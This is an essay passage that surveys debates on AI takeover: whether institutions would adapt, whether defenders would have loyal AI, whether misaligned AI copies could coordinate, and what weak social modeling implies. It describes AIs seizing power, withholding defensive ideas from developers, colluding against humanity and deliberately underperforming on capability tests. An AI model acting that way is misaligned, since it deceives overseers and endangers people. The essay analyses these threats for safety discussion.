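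A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* objected that the real world is too unpredictable to compare to chess. Someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year from now any better than the meteorologist could. Greater intelligence might make little difference in a single contest with that much uncertainty.

A reader's comment at Understanding AI replies that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, yet simple control systems can contain it because they correct it so quickly. Similarly, a faster runner can catch a slower one without predicting their path. But people, unlike hot gas, can find out that something is controlling them and look for a way to stop it.

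### Whether institutions would adapt in time

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a conversation about an AI that seeks power through persuasion. The author's friend thought such an AI would find few easy openings, because many people already compete for power and because societies, unlike software, push back against anything strange. The author answered that some historical figures have taken over countries anyway, so an AI could do it by helping the right person or people.

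The reply shows that resistance sometimes fails, but it includes only successful attempts to seize power, and many others failed. An AI that relied on a human ally, as Cortés relied on Malintzin, would also give that ally some power over it.

Two members of the *Superintelligence* reading group argued about a simpler case, an AI that only trades shares and ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. One thought that this alone would be dangerous. The other replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let a single trader dominate them, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person, on paper. If so, an AI that was unbeatable at trading could still fail because it had not foreseen how people would react to its success.

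Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents made several countries cut back on nuclear power, and that people have so far refrained from cloning humans. But he also notes that governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. He fears that even after clear warnings, some developers would go on using dangerous systems for profit or to keep up with competitors.

### Whether defenders would have AI too

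In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the leading AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives this AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters.

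Many of the defenses Buterin favors involve no modeling. Against an engineered disease, he estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick detection by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, or about 18-fold together. An air filter, like Anna's coin toss, works however clever the opponent is. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down the wolves. Against persuasion, however, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and watch for manipulation, and those assistants would have to work out what the persuader is trying to do.

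He thinks that imperfect defenses would also help, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. But this deterrence works only if the AI predicts that people would survive and fight back. An AI that was bad at predicting people might attack anyway. It would be more likely to lose, but a failed attack could still kill a great many people.

The replies to Buterin appeared under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo pointed out that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. Abram Demski added that the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would build the defenses themselves, so they could leave out the ones that mattered. Yudkowsky doubted that defense keeps up with attack even now, and asked why, if it did, nobody had already built an AI to talk people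 out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He argued that an AI would risk exposure if it withheld a good defensive idea, because its developers could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and see what the AI had missed. Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister. AI companies already fail to adopt reforms that would limit their own power, and people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. If he is right, an AI could need only a crude idea of what makes people suspicious, because their disagreements would protect it. Kokotajlo accepted that this would change if everyone at the company distrusted the AI.

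Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the leader the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo feared that well-intentioned AIs would lose if they were six months behind, and said he would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because it takes years to build physical infrastructure or carry out a takeover.

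### Whether so many AIs could act together

Large groups find it hard to keep secrets. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A conspiracy of 100 people would stay secret 37% of the time, one of 1,000 about once in 23,000 tries, and one of 300 million practically never.

If one copy of an AI would keep the secret in a given situation, though, the other copies probably would too. Carlsmith thinks copies may be able to share information and coordinate much better than groups of people. Demski thinks different companies' models could also be similar, since the companies train them with similar methods and data. An AI needs little skill to predict an ally that thinks exactly as it does, so AIs that are bad at modeling people might still coordinate well with one another. The similarity would also help the defenders, because by finding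 a flaw in one copy they would learn about all the rest.

AIs with different goals are a harder case. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide what they won. A commenter replied that one of them might do better by changing sides. If three AIs won together, each could expect about a third of everything, while humanity might offer 80% to an AI that helped defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it. Finnveden agreed that cooperation among the AIs wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would make a credible offer on that scale.

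Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly behaves itself until enough people see a chance to win together. In this comparison, each AI has to judge when the others will join in, so it has to model other AIs as well as the people it is hiding from.

### What weak social modeling would imply

Tests showing that a capable AI was bad at modeling people would be most reassuring on Carlsmith's account, because such an AI would probably get caught while people could still stop it. But his account also gives a reason to distrust the tests, because an AI that knew what its testers were afraid of might do badly on purpose. An AI's failed attempt to hide something it wants to hide is better evidence of weakness.

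On Bostrom's account, an AI's poor social skills might be reassuring only temporarily, because an AI that is excellent at AI research could acquire those skills later. Developers would therefore have to monitor both abilities.

In Karnofsky's scenario, how much AIs need social skill depends on how much people have already handed over to them. While people control the power supply, the buildings and the weapons, AIs that can't deceive or recruit anyone are in a weak position. If the AIs run most of these things, or have capable human allies, their lack of social skill matters much less.

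The chess comparison is not very reassuring unless people can find the weakness and use it. Many practice games exposed KataGo's flaw, but humanity would not get that many against a hostile AI.

An AI's weak social modeling could slow the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it does not block it. Companies would still need people for work that depends on understanding other people, such as negotiating, managing and caring for the sick. Those workers would keep their wages and some bargaining power, but AI could continue to replace people in the rest of the economy.
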